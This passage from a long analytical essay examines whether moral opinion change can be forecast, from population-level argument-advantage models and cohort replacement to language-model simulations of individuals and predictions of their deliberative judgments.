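Without an advantage (a = 0), the population's average never changes, since as many people switch one way as the other. All the net change comes from liberals who keep the advantaged opinion after hearing an argument against it.

The forecasting rule is a close relative of this equation, and it uses *log odds*. If 30% of people accept an opinion, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that number, −0.85. Adding a fixed amount to the log odds each year moves the share quickly when opinion is evenly divided and slowly when it is near 0% or 100%, and the share can never leave that range. As long as liberals and the population as a whole hold similar views, the equation for m makes the log odds rise by about dsqa per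 step, which is proportional to the advantage. A forecaster therefore needs only one line:

yearly drift in log odds = α + β × argument advantage

The forecaster gets α and β from past surveys by estimating the past trend in each of many opinions and fitting a straight line that relates the trends to the advantages.

### Tests on American opinion

*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) tested this rule on the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about moral issues since 1972. The paper examined how well the 2018 results for 63 opinions could have been forecast in 2010, 2012, 2014 or 2016. It compared the rule with two simpler forecasts, one that projected each opinion's own past trend and one that predicted no change. The measure of accuracy was the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared misses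 in percentage points.

| Forecast | Argument advantage | Past trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2010 to 2018 | 19.9 | 27.8 | 44.9 |
| From 2012 to 2018 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 44.7 |
| From 2014 to 2018 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| From 2016 to 2018 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| From 2018 to 2021, preregistered | 29.7 | 29.7 | 32.7 |
| From 2018 to 2021, without 14 items linked to events | 15.7 | 18.3 | 21.3 |

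Over eight years, the forecasts from argument advantage were the most accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 4.5 percentage points, against 5.3 for trend projection and 6.7 for predicting no change. Over two years, argument advantage and trend projection did equally well, because opinions had moved little and much of the difference between surveys was sampling error. The fitted α was always close to zero, as the theory implies, since an opinion without an advantage should not change.

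Nobody could have made the 2010 forecast in 2010, however, because researchers did not publish the argument advantages until 2021. By then, Americans had spent years hearing that bans on gay marriage were unfair, which may have led participants to connect fairness with gay marriage more readily. If so, the scores partly reflect the change they are supposed to forecast. Old and young participants give similar scores, which counts against this worry, but Strimling and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 study that nobody has directly tested whether the advantages stay stable over time.

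The 2021 test does not have this problem, because Strimling and colleagues published their forecasts and scoring method before the survey results came out. The pandemic delayed the survey and moved it from interviews to the internet, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The survey included 60 of the 102 opinions they had forecast. The forecasts from argument advantage met the criterion set in advance, which was to beat a prediction of no change, but only narrowly. Their typical miss was 5.4 points, the same as for trend projection, against 5.7 for no change. They got the direction of change right for 68% of items and trend projection did so for 60%, where guessing would get 50%.

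The theory's errors were large on free speech for people who advocate a military overthrow of the government, free speech for racists, the treatment of African Americans and police violence. The researchers suspect that the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol caused sudden shifts on these topics. On free speech for advocates of a military overthrow, predicting no change would have given a smaller error (128.2) than the theory did (160.8). The theory's second-largest error was on spanking children (93.7), which the researchers did not link to either event. When they removed the 14 items they did link to the events, argument advantage again predicted better than trend projection and got the direction of change right for 76% of the remaining items. They decided on this exclusion after seeing the data, so this result is weaker evidence than the main one. On homosexuality, which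 they did not remove, the theory's error was 3.7, against 14.9 for predicting no change. Their published forecasts run to 2030, by which time they expect the steady effect of argument to outweigh passing events.

### Ninety-four societies

In the 2025 study, Strimling and colleagues tested whether the same advantages account for moral change elsewhere. They collected repeated surveys on 33 moral issues from 94 societies and estimated how fast each norm had moved worldwide. They then had 965 people in the United States and Greece rate which arguments applied to each side. Across all the issues, argument advantage had a correlation of 0.63 with the rate of change, so it accounts for about 40% of the variation in that rate between issues. The correlation was 0.87 for a preregistered set of ten issues and 0.54 for another set of fifteen. The theory also implies that norms move faster where more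 people are liberal, because the drift depends on q, and the data modestly supported this.

This study tests explanation more than forecasting, because the researchers measured the argument advantages after opinion had changed. The most instructive failure was that support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens fell, although participants thought that harm, fairness and liberty strongly favoured it and its argument advantage of 0.47 was among the largest in the study. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the theory missed this because it leaves out changing circumstances, in this case a growing number of migrants. The theory also got the direction wrong for parents beating their children, which became slightly more acceptable although the arguments were against it.

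The immigration case leaves open what people would value on reflection. Perhaps they would support equal rights, and worries about jobs and housing pushed them the other way. Or perhaps they learned something relevant about immigration that their earlier opinion had ignored. A predictor given the migration figures might have forecast the decline without determining which explanation was true.

The data also don't show why the theory works as well as it does. Strimling and colleagues scored each opinion on loyalty, authority and purity too, and these scores predicted change about as well, but in the opposite direction (a correlation of −0.65). The researchers take this as support for their theory. But we would also expect this result if tradition and authority were losing influence for some other reason, such as growing prosperity. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people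 who grow up in economic security care more about self-expression and individual rights. Strimling and colleagues fairly reply that nobody has used his thesis to predict how much faster one norm should change than another.

### Why the equations end in unanimity

Strimling and colleagues use their model to describe changes over decades, but its equations can be run indefinitely. The population stops changing only when l(1 − m) is zero, which happens when everybody holds the advantaged opinion or when no liberal does. If only conservatives hold it, liberals will hear about it and some will convert. So if anybody holds an opinion with an advantage, everybody in the model eventually will, and the size of the advantage determines only how long this takes.

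The forecasting rule leads to the same endpoint. Acceptance of homosexuality changed fastest in the 2025 study. Its log odds rose by about 0.65 per decade, so the ratio of people who accept it to people who don't grew by a factor of 1.9 every ten years. At this rate, a population that starts at 30% acceptance reaches 45% after one decade, then 61%, 75%, 85% and 92%. Taken literally, the rule implies that everyone would eventually accept homosexuality.

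Opinion may eventually become unanimous, but the rule is no evidence for this, because its equation always leads to unanimity. If a fifth of the population will never change its mind, acceptance might instead rise along the same kind of curve towards a ceiling of 80%. The table compares this curve with the original, with the new curve's speed set so that both reach 45% after ten years.

| Years from the start | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
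|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant drift in log odds | 30% | 45% | 61% | 75% | 85% | 92% |
| Same kind of curve, ceiling at 80% | 30% | 45% | 59% | 69% | 74% | 77% |

After twenty years the curves are only two points apart, which is less than the typical error of the forecasts in the American tests. A researcher who preferred the second curve would have forecast about as well but reached a different endpoint. The researchers sensibly chose log odds because a percentage cannot go above 100, but this choice set the endpoint at 100% before they had looked at any data.

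Even if the two-group model were exactly right about how people respond to arguments, its endpoint would not be what they would think after reflecting. In the model, people hear arguments in proportion to how many others hold each opinion, so a popular opinion gets a larger hearing. Someone designing a reflection procedure would probably want people to hear both sides equally often. That amounts to replacing m in the equations with ½. Among conservatives, the number switching each way is then equal when half of them hold the opinion. Among liberals, it is equal when

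1 − l = (1 − a)l, so l = 1/(2 − a)

With an advantage of ½, two thirds of liberals end up holding the opinion. If half the population is liberal, 58% of the whole population holds it. This balanced hearing leaves people divided, whereas ordinary conversation makes them unanimous, even though they are equally susceptible to the same arguments in both cases. The balanced version isn't a serious model of reflection either, since its people keep switching back and forth forever and never remember what they heard last time. But the comparison shows how much of the model's unanimity comes from the majority being heard more often.

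### What the theory's defenders can claim

The theory is worth taking seriously despite its endpoint. Extending a trend line forecasts an opinion without explaining why it has been rising. A forecast based on argument advantage uses the reasons people accept, which are closer to the information needed to forecast idealized values. The method also works for opinions that no survey has asked about before, as long as someone measures which arguments apply. Over eight years, its forecasts were more accurate than those based on the opinion's own history, although the advantages were measured late.

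*Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) compared 35 moral policies in the General Social Survey. People who did better on a short verbal test were more likely to support policies with an argument advantage. Across the policies, the size of this advantage had a correlation of 0.85 with the effect of verbal ability on support, after adjusting for education, income, age and several other differences. Yudkowsky defined extrapolated volition partly as what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A defender of that idea can say that if people who follow arguments more easily already lean towards the advantaged side, this is a hint about the direction in which better thinking leads.

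The hint is weaker for conservatives. Eriksson and colleagues found that verbal ability made the most difference among liberals and progressively less towards the conservative end. Similarly, the study of political discussion found that liberals who often talked about politics were more likely to hold liberal moral opinions than those who seldom did, while the amount of discussion made little difference among conservatives. The two-group model implies this pattern, because its conservatives respond equally to both sides and move only when the people around them have moved. If the model is right about them, a forecast that conservatives will eventually agree with liberals is a forecast of what they will hear most, and it gives little reason to think that they would find the liberal arguments better after weighing them.

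The theory also treats the arguments as fixed. When the man at the dinner table first argued with his daughter, he did not think that eating pork harmed anybody who mattered, so he would not have ticked the box for harm. An argument from harm could influence him only after the book about pigs changed his mind about which arguments applied. If enough people changed their minds in this way, the argument advantage of vegetarianism would rise, and a forecast based on the old score would be too low. The score reflects only the reasons people now connect with an opinion, so it misses reasons they haven't yet come to see as relevant, which ideal reflection is supposed to supply.

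The score also gives harm, fairness and liberty arguments equal weight, because participants tick or rate each kind separately and the results are averaged. Someone might think that liberty and fairness both favour one side of a question about killing, but that the harm argument for the other side outweighs the two combined. On reflection, this person would reject the side with the argument advantage.

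### Forecasting from birth years

The moral argument theory describes people who hear arguments and switch sides. Much of the change in public opinion may instead come from cohort replacement, in which people keep the opinions they formed in youth and younger generations with different opinions replace older ones.

Suppose a population of adults is divided into six equal age groups, from people in their twenties to people in their seventies. In the youngest group, 70% accept some moral view, and the share falls by ten points with each older group, to 20% of the oldest. The average is 45%. Ten years later, the oldest group has died, a new group has come of age, and the other five have kept their views. If 70% of the newcomers accept the view, as the previous youngest group did, the average is 53.3%. If 80% of them accept it, the average is 55%, and if only 50% do, it is 50%. A forecaster who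 knew nothing about the newcomers would still be close, because five of the six groups were already adults when the forecast was made. After sixty years, all six groups will be new, so birth years will no longer help the forecaster.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, the sociologists Stephen Vaisey and Kevin Kiley (2021) tested whether adults change their minds for good or have settled opinions and just answer a little differently from day to day. They used three panels of the General Social Survey, in which the same people answered the same questions three times, about two years apart. If people change their minds for good, their answers in neighbouring interviews should be more alike than their answers in the first and last, whereas the gap between interviews should make no difference if their opinions are settled. Settled opinions explained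 the answers better in 71% of the 536 combinations of question and panel, and lasting change did in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Only three questions showed lasting change in every panel, and they were about habits or possessions: reading a newspaper, going to a bar, and having a gun in the house.

Moral opinions differ in how much they change through younger generations replacing older ones. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, studied 56 survey questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. For each question they fitted one model in which opinion depended only on a person's year of birth and another in which each generation's opinion could also drift over time. They then divided the variation explained by the first model by the variation explained by the second. A ratio near 1 means that birth year accounts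 for nearly all the variation the second model explains. For American views on homosexuality the ratio was about 0.67, so generations differed a great deal but opinion within each generation also shifted. The ratio tended to be higher for topics that people in a country found hard to discuss, such as abortion, euthanasia and suicide, which means that opinions on these topics changed more through replacement.

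These results are more compatible than they seem with a theory in which discussion drives moral change. Eriksson and colleagues assume that young people begin with their elders' current opinions, then discuss and change them more than older people do. Each generation would then settle on opinions somewhat further along the trend than the one before. Under this assumption, birth year would predict the change even though discussion caused it, and a survey of adults would find mostly settled opinions.

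The numbers are also consistent with some change among adults. In the 63 opinions that Strimling and colleagues studied, the typical shift over eight years was 6.7 points, or about three points over the four years a panel lasts. Even if all of that came from adults changing their minds, it would be hard to see because people's answers vary from one interview to the next. Vaisey and Kiley say that lasting change could happen at rates too low for their data to detect. Their method can show that there is no sign of change on a question, but it can't measure how many people have changed.

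Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey found no clear relation between how hard a topic was to discuss and how much opinion on it had moved. This conflicts with the theory that argument is the main cause of change, which predicts that opinion should move more slowly on topics people avoid, since they hear fewer arguments about them. Some other influence on the young, such as schooling, television or the company of openly gay classmates, may cause the changes that the theory attributes to argument. The data cannot settle this because each survey sampled different people. They also cannot fully separate the effects of age, period and generation, because a person's age and the survey year together determine the year of birth.

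For the next decade or two, a forecaster who knows only how opinions differ by birth year might do as well as one who has measured every argument. The 2022 study can't show which would forecast better, because it compared argument advantage with trend projection and with no change, but not with a forecast from birth years. Still, a forecast from birth years could correctly predict when a majority will accept assisted dying without including any of the reasons people accept it, so it would give no basis for predicting what they would accept under better conditions for deliberation.

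### How experts did

Forecasters could also draw on the judgement of social scientists. Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, ran two tournaments to test that judgement. Teams of social scientists received historical data on a topic, such as ideological preferences, political polarization, life satisfaction or racial bias, and submitted monthly forecasts for a year. The first tournament drew 86 teams. The second, six months later, drew 120 and let teams update their forecasts with new data.

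On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as a historical average, a straight line through past data, or a random walk, which uses the latest value as the forecast. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better when they had expertise in the topic, came from several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

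The tournament topics were related to moral opinion but did not measure it directly, and the forecasts covered only one year. In the American tests, two years were too short for argument advantage to predict better than a trend line, so a year of monthly forecasts would probably be too short to show the value of a good theory even if some team had one. The tournaments show that knowing a lot about how societies change did not, by itself, help people forecast the next twelve months.

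### Language models as forecasters

Language models are trained on far more moral argument than any social scientist has read, and researchers have begun to ask whether they can forecast moral change. The models' *cutoff*, the date at which their training text ends, makes this hard to test. A model trained on text from 2024 may appear to forecast opinion in 2018 when it is only reproducing information from its training text.

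*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, used 38 gigabytes of mostly English text spanning nine centuries (1221 to 2022). The researchers trained a separate version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, on each century's text to represent the people of that century. They then asked each version thousands of questions about moral dilemmas and outlooks and summarized its answers as 19 numbers. In one task, PG-Predict, an algorithm is given the preferences of successive centuries and must produce a model whose values resemble those of later centuries.

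Qiu and colleagues tried two strategies. One trained the model on the latest century's preferences, and the other projected the change between past centuries forward and trained on the result. The better strategy depended on the training method. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, training on the latest century's preferences scored highest, at 31.7, and extrapolating scored between 29.8 and 31.3. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older standard method, the best extrapolation scored 29.5, and the best score from the latest century's preferences was 23.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

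A more basic weakness of the test is that Llama 3 had already learned from modern text before the researchers trained it further on text from, say, the sixteenth century, so every version carried some knowledge of what came later. The scores also measure resemblance to another model rather than to people who lived in that century, and Qiu and colleagues report that the models standing in for those people had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Finally, PG-Predict gives more weight to centuries further in the future, so it counts whatever came later as progress. That is a large assumption about idealized values, and it means the benchmark could not detect a century in which people's morals got worse.

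Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, divided respondents to the World Values Survey into 28 Chinese and 23 American groups by sex, age, education and income, and took each group's most common answer to each question. They trained several language models on how these answers changed between the 2006–07 and 2011–12 surveys, then had the models predict the 2017–18 answers. The questions covered ten broad themes, including economics, security and politics as well as ethics and religion.

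For example, GLM4-9B, one of the models, scored 54 out of 100 when given only a description of an American group. With training on past changes and the group's previous answer, it scored 76, rising to 80 when the researchers also supplied important news events from the years in between. On questions missing from the earliest survey, the scores were 50, 72 and 77.

The jump from 54 to 76 is weak evidence of skill at forecasting change, because a group's most common answer often stays the same for six years, and a forecaster who always repeated the previous answer might score very well. Pi and colleagues do not report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from forecasting change. The step from 76 to 80 depends on events from 2012 to 2016, which a forecaster in 2011 could not have known, so it is not a forecast made in advance. It does support the idea that a predictor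 has to know what will happen to people as well as how they respond. All the models came out years after 2018, so their training text may have included the answers to the questions or commentary on them.

Neither study scored a model on moral change that happened after its training cutoff. One way to do this would be to train a model from scratch only on text up to a past date. Researchers could ask a model trained on text up to 1971 to predict how American views on premarital sex or the death penalty would change, then compare its answers with five decades of data from the General Social Survey, which began in 1972. Such a model would have much less text to learn from than current ones. Researchers would also need to check the dates of its training texts, since a reprint of an old book may carry a modern introduction, and Qiu and colleagues found that historical collections often contain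 mislabelled documents. Even if no later text got in, the test would need a strong baseline. American opinion became more liberal on most moral questions over those decades, so a model that always guessed "more liberal" would often be right without having learned anything about particular arguments.

The other way is to forecast now and wait for later surveys. Strimling and colleagues have published forecasts for 102 American opinions up to 2030, based on surveys up to 2018. Researchers could ask a current language model the same questions, record its answers, and compare its accuracy with that of forecasts from argument advantage, trend lines and birth years when the later surveys arrive. To learn more than which method is best at short range, they would need to include questions on which the methods disagree, such as immigrants' rights, where the balance of arguments and the recent trend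 point in opposite directions.

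## Predicting how individual people change their minds

A forecast of public opinion can be accurate while being wrong about many individuals, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. The argument that a predictor would learn idealized values requires accurate predictions about individuals, because individuals are the ones who deliberate.

Predicting the man could mean predicting what he thinks now about eating pork, what he will think after reading the book about pigs, or what he would think after years of careful reflection. Each is harder to predict than the one before. In the earlier notation, they are his present state x(t), the next state x(t+1) after a known input u(t), and the state at the end of a long series of good inputs. Researchers have plenty of data on people's present judgments, much less on how individuals respond to a moral argument, and hardly any on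 what they conclude after long thought.

### What people think now

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how well a language model could answer questions as particular people would. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated these tasks. The researchers gave the model some information about each participant and told it to answer as that person would.

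The table shows results for 150 survey questions from the paper's revised version, which used Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The last column shows each method's score on a scale where the crudest guess is 0% and people's own consistency is 100%.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency | Progress from crudest guess to own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
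| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model given the same, and trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

People often cite a figure of 85% for this study, which comes from an earlier version. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Always guessing the most common answer would score 75% on that scale, so the last column is a better measure of how much the model's predictions reflected individual differences. Demographic facts such as age, gender and race added almost nothing, while a two-hour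 interview took the model halfway from that baseline to matching people as well as they matched themselves.

The ceiling on accuracy may be higher than people's own consistency. Suppose a woman has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but gives the opposite answer one time in ten, through carelessness or mood. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a prediction based on her settled view will match any single answer 90% of the time. If every question were like this and everyone slipped equally often, a consistency of 79.5% would imply a ceiling of about 88%. If people were instead perfectly steady on some questions and answered the others at random, the ceiling would be 79.5%. Under these simplified assumptions, the best model was between 4 and 13 percentage points below the ceiling.

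Much of the model's success came from using what people had already disclosed. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. This information is useful for knowing where people stand, but it includes little about how they would revise their views.

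The model was also worse at predicting what people did than what they said. The economic games, in which participants decided how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger, are the part of the study closest to moral behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.29 when it had the interview and the survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated people were too inclined to maximize their earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people understand themselves and what values they express, but not how those values affect their behaviour when money is at stake.

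Only some of the survey questions were moral ones, so measuring how stable people's moral views are takes studies of moral judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which somebody could save five lives by sacrificing one. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and rated the same acts again about a week later. Of the ratings, 49% changed, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. A forecaster who predicted that everyone would repeat their first answer would therefore have been on the wrong side about one time in seven. The correlation between the two weeks was 0.66. Earlier studies of other moral questionnaires had found correlations between 0.44 and 0.82, so the ratings of these dilemmas don't seem unusually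 unstable.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025) examined whether people who answer inconsistently are harder to predict. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, including how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and how much they drank. Each session contained 60 choices, including six that appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated choice 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when some features favored one patient and some favored the other.

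The researchers then trained a small neural network on some of each participant's choices and tested it on that person's other choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady both in their answers and in the rule that best fitted their choices than for people who were steady in both. For most training sessions, its predictions for the unsteady group also got worse the more choices participants had made since training. Answers were less stable when participants found the choice difficult or weighed more features, and slightly less stable when they took longer to decide. This is a problem for the inference from prediction to idealized values, because it suggests that people are hardest to predict on the questions that give them most to think about.

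Some participants relied more and more on one feature as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues note that they may have been working out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Only the first would be a step towards their idealized values, but the choices could look the same either way. The researchers conclude that methods need data on people's reasons as well as their choices.

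Without information about a particular person, language models tend to give one answer where people disagree. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked several models from 2024 and 2025 to choose which patient should receive a kidney. The models picked the less popular patient in 0.2% to 6% of their answers, compared with 17% for human participants. Some models also departed from the majority on how much a patient's dependents should count. Further training on a small number of human decisions brought the models closer to the human pattern, but they still did not fully reflect how uncertain people were.

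In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) aimed to model human choice in general. They fine-tuned a language model on Psych-101, a large collection of people's responses in psychological experiments, and they present the result, also called Centaur, as a foundation model of human cognition. Their critics accept that the model predicts behaviour but dispute that it is a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people make choices and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to calling a system human-like just because its outputs match people's, and argues that researchers should compare the internal processes too.

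The demand for human-like processes is stricter than the question about idealized values requires. A system could know what people would think after reflection without thinking as they do, as long as it responded to new conditions as they would. The complaint about the missing mechanism matters more. Like the transformer that predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity, Centaur might be accurate in familiar experiments and unreliable in conditions unlike any in its training data. Those data also come from cognitive experiments, so Centaur's record is weak evidence of how well it would predict moral deliberation.

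### Who moves after hearing an argument

To predict how the man will respond to the book about pigs, a forecaster needs to know something about what persuades him. The moral argument theory assumes that only conservatives respond to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. Jansson and Strimling tested this assumption on individuals in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (2025). In 2018, they asked American volunteers to rate their agreement with nine positions from −100 to 100, and about a week later the volunteers rated the positions again. Before the second rating, one randomly chosen group read a short argument from care or fairness for each position, a second group read arguments from loyalty, authority or purity, and a third read none.

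On same-sex marriage, for example, the fairness argument was that a ban is a form of discrimination, and the other argument was that stable relationships are the foundation of a stable society. The analysis covered the 375 people who completed both surveys and passed the attention checks. The table shows the average change in agreement across the nine positions.

| | No argument | Loyalty, authority or purity | Care or fairness |
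|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |

These averages fit the theory well. Conservatives moved towards the position after either kind of argument, while liberals did so only after arguments from care or fairness. The researchers measured opinions straight after participants read a few sentences, so the experiment doesn't show whether the changes lasted.

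Predicting the average change well, however, helps very little in predicting a given person's change. The liberals who read about care or fairness moved by 5.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. A prediction of no change for each of them would typically have been off by 18.4 points, and a prediction of the exact average would have been off by 17.5. These figures are for each person's average over nine issues. On a single issue the standard deviation was about 48 points, so knowing the average would have made almost no difference.

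Most of this variation appeared even among people who read nothing, whose changes had a standard deviation of 16 points for conservatives and 17 for liberals. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, about six in ten conservatives who read about care or fairness moved towards the positions, compared with about four in ten who read nothing. The kind of argument and the person's ideology together accounted for less than 5% of the variation in how far people moved. Much of the rest may be unpredictable noise, so the low figure does not refute the theory's account of individuals. But it does mean that someone could forecast shifts in public opinion very well and still do barely better than guessing at who shifted.

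Some individual differences were predictable. After the second survey, participants filled in a questionnaire that scored from 0 to 5 how much they cared about each kind of moral concern. Among those who had read arguments from care or fairness, each extra point on those concerns was associated with a shift about 11 points larger. Once the analysis included these scores, knowing whether someone was liberal or conservative no longer improved the prediction. The arguments might have influenced participants' answers, but Jansson and Strimling found no significant difference in scores between the groups.

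People also seem to change some kinds of opinion less easily than others. Luttrell and Togans (2021) review studies in which people who saw an attitude as a moral matter were less likely to change it in response to persuasive arguments or group pressure. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* found that moral appeals were more persuasive than other appeals against attitudes that already had a moral basis, while other appeals were more persuasive against attitudes with less of one. If the man had eaten meat mostly out of habit, this would suggest that an article about heart disease should move him more than a book about the suffering of pigs. But the book moved him more, which can happen because the finding holds only on average.

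Language models can also forecast the effects of experiments. Park and colleagues had their simulated participants take part in the same five experiments as the real ones, including one on how a person's perceived intentions affect how much others blame them. When the model had the interviews and survey answers, the correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.92, though five experiments are too few for this to mean much. The simulated effects were also far too large. The median was 4.9 times the real one, and 8.2 times when the model had only demographic facts.

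These effects are differences between groups divided by the variation within them, so they come out too large if the simulated people are too alike. On the survey questions, answers simulated from demographic facts varied only 70% as much as real answers. The same lack of variety in the experiments would inflate the effects only about 1.4 times, so the simulated people probably also reacted too strongly.

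A simulation that exaggerated every influence on people by the same factor would reach the right endpoint at the wrong speed, like model C compared with model A. But the errors were not uniform. In one experiment, the real effect (0.04) was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The simulations based on demographic facts showed a clear positive effect, and those based only on survey answers showed a clear negative one. The simulations that included the interview showed no significant effect, in line with the real participants. A simulation that gets the large effects right and the small ones wrong could forecast many experiments and still be mistaken about where people would settle, as with the lapse rate in models A and B.

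*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes another approach, a model named SOCRATES trained on individual responses in experiments. On studies it had not seen, this training improved the match between the simulated and real distributions of answers by 26%. This is also a result about groups, and a model can correctly predict how many people will change their minds while being wrong about which people will.

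Researchers have begun to simulate moral discussions as well as single arguments. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), language models played characters with different politics, personalities and other traits, judged moral dilemmas and then debated them. Before the debate, all but one of the models tended to blame the person who described the dilemma more than human judges did. If moral views have tipping points, a simulation that starts from the wrong opinions could predict the wrong final opinions even if it models every exchange correctly.

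A better test would use a real *deliberative poll*, in which a random sample of citizens answers questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and answers again. Researchers could simulate each participant from their first answers, simulate the discussions, and compare each participant's simulated change with the real one. The simulation would have to do better than a forecast that nobody changes their answers, and predict both who moved and how far the average moved.

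### What people would think after long thought

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to predict what people conclude when they think for longer. It focused on *slow judgments*, which are answers that take a long time because they require reasoning, research or discussion. Slow judgments are expensive to collect, so Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried to predict them from many quick judgments and a few slow ones. Evans's slides *Predicting Slow Judgment* describe an AI agent that takes whichever action people would most approve of after a slow judgment, which is close to acting on their idealized values.

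The researchers collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Some questions required rough estimation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. For others, participants judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web for evidence. Participants gave a probability for each question three times, first within seconds and then after more time. They gave their final answer within four and a quarter minutes for the estimation questions and within eight minutes for the political statements.

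Evans and colleagues tested several algorithms. Some worked like film recommendation systems, which predict a person's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Another, a Bayesian regression, pooled everyone's judgments of a question and ignored who had made them and what the question was. The table shows the mean squared error for predictions of the slow judgments (lower is better).

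| Prediction | Political statements | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best algorithm, with all the slow judgments in the training data | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Best algorithm, with 97% of those slow judgments removed | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| Full confidence in the true answer | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| Average human judgment, given whether the statement was true | 0.112 | 0.111 |

Removing nearly all the slow judgments made the predictions only a little worse, partly because participants' quick and slow judgments were so similar. The result is therefore only weak evidence that quick judgments can substitute for slow ones. The algorithms also could not use differences between individuals, which could hardly be distinguished from noise. The regression that ignored who made each judgment did about as well as any method that used this information. Evans and colleagues (*Predicting Human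 Deliberative Judgments*, 2018) judged the dataset unsuitable for its purpose.

The row for full confidence in the true answer shows that a forecaster who knew the truth and assumed everyone would find it did much worse than one who always said 50%, because people were often unsure or mistaken even after their extra minutes. Accurate forecasts of their slow judgments would therefore have included their mistakes. Researchers can measure those mistakes on factual questions, where they know the truth, but they have no answer key for moral questions.

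All of the questions had factual answers, though Evans and colleagues wrote that their method didn't require this. They began a task closer to a value judgment, in which researchers rated how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, but they got too few ratings from volunteers. Ought, which ran the study with Evans's group at Oxford, lists the data-collection app as discontinued on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*. If anyone has since repeated the experiment with moral questions, the result is not well known. The weak scores of 2018 are poor evidence about current systems, because a modern language model could answer many of the factual questions itself, which would help it predict what people conclude about them. No comparable shortcut exists for moral questions.

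A moral version of the dataset would have to account for people who answer the same question differently without having changed their minds. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people a yes-or-no moral question, then ask again after a month of reflection that really changes the minds of 100 of them. Suppose also that 14% of answers would flip anyway, as in the study of sacrificial dilemmas. Then 86 of the 100 people who changed their minds would give a different answer the second time, but so would 126 of the 900 who did not. Most of the apparent changes of mind would be noise, and an algorithm trained to predict them would mostly learn to predict careless answers. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking each person three times before the month and three times after, and using the majority answer from each set. If people's slips were independent, chance flips would fall to about 3%, and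 roughly three quarters of the people who switched would really have changed their minds.

Accurate predictions of people's present judgments would provide a starting point for forecasting what they would think after long reflection. Predicting how people respond to an argument would test a model of how their views change, but only for views close to those they already hold.

People can change their moral views during a single interview. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers interviewed people about kidney allocation. When asked for their reasons, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter. Another came to see the number of hours a patient could work as a sign of their quality of life after the transplant. A model fitted to the choices these people made before the interview would have given those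 features the wrong weights afterwards. Ideal reflection would involve many more such changes.

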